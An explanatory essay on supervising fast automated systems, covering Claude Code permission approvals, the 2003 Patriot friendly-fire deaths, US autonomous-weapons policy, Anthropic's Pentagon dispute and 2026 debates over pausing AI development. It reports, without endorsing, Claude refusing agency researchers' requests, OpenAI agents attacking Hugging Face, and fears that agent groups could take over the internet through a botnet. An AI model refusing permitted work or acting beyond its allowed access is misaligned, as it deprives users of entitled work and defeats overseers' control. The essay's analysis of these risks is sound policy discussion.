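Users of AI agents also approve most permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of them. Most of these requests are probably harmless and should be accepted, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. Many of the doctors' overrides were medically justified too. A better test would mix a few dangerous requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many people accept the dangerous ones. A post on Microsoft Tech Community mentions approval prompts being ignored in red-team tests, where testers play the attacker, but gives no rate.

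Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In another 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed, which is faster but catches a mistake only after it has begun.

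Limiting what an AI agent can do can make human approval more useful, because the agent has to ask for it less often. Anthropic says that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. For a programmer who received 200 requests a day and needed 30 seconds to read each one properly, that would cut the reading time from 100 minutes to 16. People are much more likely to check requests carefully when doing so takes 16 minutes a day rather than 100.

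### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Armies had to work out how to supervise fast machines long before AI agents existed. The Patriot, an American missile system, shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode its computer fires unless somebody intervenes, and in semi-automatic mode a person has to order each shot.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly planes. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting it, but nobody was hurt.

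A human crew approved the Patriot shot that brought down the Tornado. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the crew had fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. The plane's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture, so the crew had little to go on except the computer's label. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

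Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's launchers in the Navy case were on standby, a limit that kept them from firing. When the computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer lifted that limit by telling the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. By this account, the officer meant to prepare for a shot, but only the standby setting had been preventing one.

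In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews had run the system in a largely automatic mode and that the Army had trained them to trust the software. It also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and poor communication between units, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in a war with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very small error rate could produce a few deaths.

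Automatic operation was meant to cope with a heavy missile attack. In 2003, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, according to the board, destroyed eight for certain and probably the ninth. In 1991, when a software fault kept a Patriot from engaging an Iraqi Scud, the missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much readiness the Army could lose before tighter control caused more deaths than it prevented. If tighter control had prevented all three deaths, and each of the nine missiles would have killed 28 people if it had got through, the two would have been equal when the chance of missing each missile rose by 3 ÷ (9 × 28), or about 1.2 percentage points. Most of the missiles would probably have killed far fewer people, which would make a larger loss of readiness acceptable. Neither inquiry published an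 estimate of how many missiles a more cautious crew would have missed, so the loss of readiness is plausible but unmeasured.

Better identification equipment avoids most of this conflict, because a crew that can tell a plane is friendly does not need extra time to decide.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

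The directive relies on checks before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need this senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. Waiting for approval is most dangerous during such attacks. But the Patriot was also supposed to target missiles, and it killed three airmen, so the safety of the exemption depends on whether the weapon can distinguish a missile from a plane.

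### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

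Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians in danger. This is a claim about accidents, and the Patriot deaths give it some support, although the Patriot systems were much simpler. He also warned that AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, which would be deliberate misuse by the customer.

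According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Department of War feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation. Officials also held that the law, not the company selling a product, should determine how the military uses it.

After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic's terms limit what the department can do with Claude, while the ban prevents the department and its contractors from using Claude at all on those contracts.

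| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, four days after announcing it |
| August | A federal court in California finds one designation unlawful |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

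The two courts reached different results mainly because they applied different laws. The California court held that the law before it required a bad motive, and found none in Anthropic's conduct. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority of the Washington court held that the law before it required no bad motive and that Hegseth's judgement only had to be reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

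Anthropic argues that the September decision upholding the ban exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government replies that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless Anthropic wins its challenge, the ban stands, and contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts.

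### Did the limits cost any defensive capability?

As evidence, the government told the appeals court that Claude had declined questions from one agency's researchers. It also cited a possible operation that, according to Anthropic, would have breached the company's terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the department's installed copy of Claude Gov, the version for government customers, but the court still thought that Anthropic could influence the model through its training and updates.

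This evidence shows that a refusal was possible, which was enough for a court that asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable. The evidence does not show that Anthropic's limits caused an operation to fail or an enemy attack to succeed. The refusals are also weak evidence about the contract terms, since a model's training can make it refuse a request that the contract allows.

Anthropic said in February that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The company has an interest in saying so, and it might not know about classified work. If the department never proposed an operation because it expected a refusal, neither side would have a record of it.

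Anthropic and the Pentagon's sharpest disagreement about an emergency concerned a hypothetical missile attack. The Washington Post reported in February that a Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defense official said Amodei had answered, in effect, that the department could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let the department use Claude for missile defense. If the official was right, the military would have had to call Anthropic when it had perhaps 30 minutes to act, whereas by Anthropic's account its terms would have caused no delay.

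The ban may also weaken defence. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that excluding Anthropic could limit the government's access to advanced AI, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in the Mythos model's hacking skills. They also fear that other developers will avoid setting safeguards if the department can punish them for it. These are also forecasts, and because the officials were arguing against the ban, they had no reason to dwell on substitutes. The department can buy from other developers, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. That agreement reduces the loss from both Anthropic's limits and the ban.

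The department could measure the loss by running the same defensive exercise with Claude under Anthropic's terms, with Claude without those terms, and with a competitor's model, then comparing how many simulated attacks succeeded. Neither the department nor Anthropic has published such a test.

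## Slowing or pausing AI development

A pause is the broadest limit on AI because it can prevent a model from being built, not just block some requests to it as a safety filter does. It is meant to keep developers from building and releasing systems before they know how to make them safe.

Critics of a pause point to three risks it could increase. Rivals who do not pause may build the same systems with less care. People who defend computer networks may have to wait for better tools while attackers improve theirs. And everyone would stay exposed for longer to dangers that AI might reduce, such as disease.

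### State risk and transition risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows the longer the condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from moving into a new condition. It depends on how people make the move and generally not on how long they take.

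The EA Forum page suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. Waiting does not by itself reduce such a risk, but people can use the time to prepare. Some inventions bring both a transition risk and a lasting one. Building the first nuclear weapons was a transition, and the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since.

When both risks are small, the total is roughly:

Total risk = (state risk per year × years of delay) + transition risk after the delay

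Another year of delay lowers the total risk if safety work during that year reduces the transition risk by more than the state risk added by waiting. Further delay stops helping once the two amounts are equal.

Suppose that launching a powerful AI system today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). The table shows the total risk under three sets of assumptions.

| Delay | Safety work halves the transition risk each year, state risk 1% a year | Safety work cuts the transition risk by a tenth each year, state risk 1% a year | Safety work halves the transition risk each year, state risk 4% a year |
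|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 years | 4.5% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| 3 years | 4.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| 4 years | 4.6% | 10.6% | 16.6% |

If safety work is fast and the state risk is low, a three-year delay is best. A fourth year would cut the transition risk by about 0.6 percentage points but add one percentage point of state risk. If safety work is slow, delay achieves nothing. If the state risk is 4% a year, perhaps because careless rivals are catching up, a one-year delay helps slightly, but a two-year delay is worse than none.

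### Bostrom's later work on timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life if:

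(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which nobody can test in advance. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time. In this model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and there is no point in waiting long if it is very slow.

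Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once developers have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system, because researchers can then test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

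These calculations count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if those generations are counted. In a preface to an online version of the paper, he writes that choosing the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

The paper still drew strong objections. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion, a reader complained that Bostrom should have stated his central assumption more prominently. Another replied that it was in the title, which mentions "existing people", and that governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care relatively little about foreigners.

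Even people alive today would disagree about when to launch advanced AI. Bostrom points out that someone old or gravely ill has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and healthy, who has time to wait for a safer one.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

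Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, when there is a capable system to study. It also depends on safety work being fast, as in the first column of the table.

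His essay, which links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", proposes that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. It does not call for a halt to training. To stop China from overtaking the United States in the meantime, he supports restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

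Several of his rivals agreed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Trump did not, and Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

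Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a model without waiting for its competitors. But one company's delay does not resolve Amodei's concern that the whole industry is moving too fast, because its rivals can carry on.

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI both published further proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on recursive self-improvement. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), one limit would bar developers for about 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

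OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so they would have to agree on a method before they could share a limit. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

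Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the first reason fairly weak. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If every country paused, no rival could overtake the United States, and the disagreement would be about how much good AI can do and whether anyone knows how to build it safely. Zvi finds no explanation in Amodei's essay for his confidence about safety.

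Others distrust the motives behind the proposals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that favour it over competitors. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one. But Anthropic's own delay gives its competitors time to catch up.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it also slowed the release of new models. Axios reported that the training pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

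In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that staff could work on safety and security. It says this had "a real competitive cost", but its November statement doesn't give the size of the cost or the length of the pause.

OpenAI may have had reasons besides safety to discuss a pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman discussed a joint pause with staff in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free computers for paying customers, which would make a pause cheaper than it looks.

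Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also paused releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

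UA.News reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models harder to steal. The number of repairs does not show how much the risk of theft fell, since one serious weakness can matter more than thousands of small ones. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which will recover part of the lost time.

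Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 models that Google launched between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have begun developing them before Anthropic announced its delay, so the launches show that Google did not stop work, but they don't show that it sped up to take advantage of the delay.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor these reports on Anthropic mention any loss to defenders, but that is only weak evidence that there was none. Defenders could keep using models already released, so a training delay would affect them only later, when the next model arrived six weeks late. Anyone whose network was breached during those weeks could not know that the missing model might have helped.

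The effect also depends on how far attackers' models trail defenders'. If open-weight models are about five months behind the best hosted ones, a six-week delay by every leading developer would shorten defenders' lead to about three and a half months, provided that open-weight developers kept up their pace. Some may slow down too, because they can train their models on stronger models' answers, and a delay would leave them with less to copy.

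Estimates of the medical harm from a delay need similar caution. About 7 million people die in six weeks at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, but a six-week delay would add only the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. Bostrom also expects new treatments to take time because they need clinical trials. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still supports slowing down.

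### The flaws and attacks of autumn 2026

Less than a month after OpenAI announced the flaws in PHP in October, AI found another in Java, a programming language that most US government agencies and large American companies use. The Cato Institute argues that without these discoveries, attackers might have caused much worse damage. It concludes that defenders need better tools than attackers have and can get them only if AI development continues.

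Supporters of a slowdown can point to the same discoveries. A model that finds a flaw in software behind most of the world's websites would be very useful to a criminal. Repairs also cause problems. The Cato Institute attributes some of the outages in the week of 11 November, including those at banks and the National Security Agency, to a rapid series of security updates. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them, slower progress would give organisations time to catch up.

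OpenAI announced the PHP flaws a month after it paused training. It may have found them before the pause or with a different model, but the pause did not prevent the warning. Pausing the training of new models therefore doesn't have to stop defenders from using existing ones. A pause that also withdrew released models would be much more dangerous for defenders.

Attacks increased during the same months. According to Eurasia Review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Amazon described a campaign against universities in East Asia in which some attempts failed, but in one case the attackers found and used a previously unknown flaw. South Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks, though that figure covers all reported hacking, whether or not AI was involved.

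Landymore (2026) observes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the hacks and outages made warnings about AI more urgent. But a pause in the autumn could not have taken back tools attackers already had, such as the open-source ARTEX.

Many of the weaknesses in the British cases were also familiar ones that organisations had neglected for years and could have repaired without a more advanced model. This weakens the claim that a pause would leave defenders helpless. The PHP and Java flaws support that claim better, because people had overlooked them until AI found them. To weigh this evidence, an analyst would need to know how many serious flaws each new model helped defenders repair in time and how many it helped attackers exploit first.

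### When safety work leads to riskier systems

Time spent on safety can also change what developers are willing to release. This is a form of risk compensation, like driving faster when wearing a seat belt. In a hypothetical example, a company refuses to release any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Its newest model has an 8% chance, so the company withholds it. A year of safety work lowers the chance to 4%, and the company releases the model. The model is safer, but the risk to the public from its release has risen from zero to 4%.

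*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and people who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction, because it can persuade such people to go ahead with deployment.

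Early safety improvements in aviation exposed more people to danger by making mass air travel possible. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Later improvements made each flight far safer, and passengers had little reason to offset that benefit by demanding more reckless flying. AI developers may have more to gain from taking extra risks as safety improves, since a more capable model can be worth a great deal, but nobody has measured how much of their safety work they offset in this way.

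The design of a limit affects how much such offsetting can occur. Under OpenAI's proposal, better safeguards would allow a developer to move to a more capable system, so the risk might stay near whatever level the standard accepts. Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait applies however safe the company believes the model is, although two weeks may be too short to discover that this belief is wrong.
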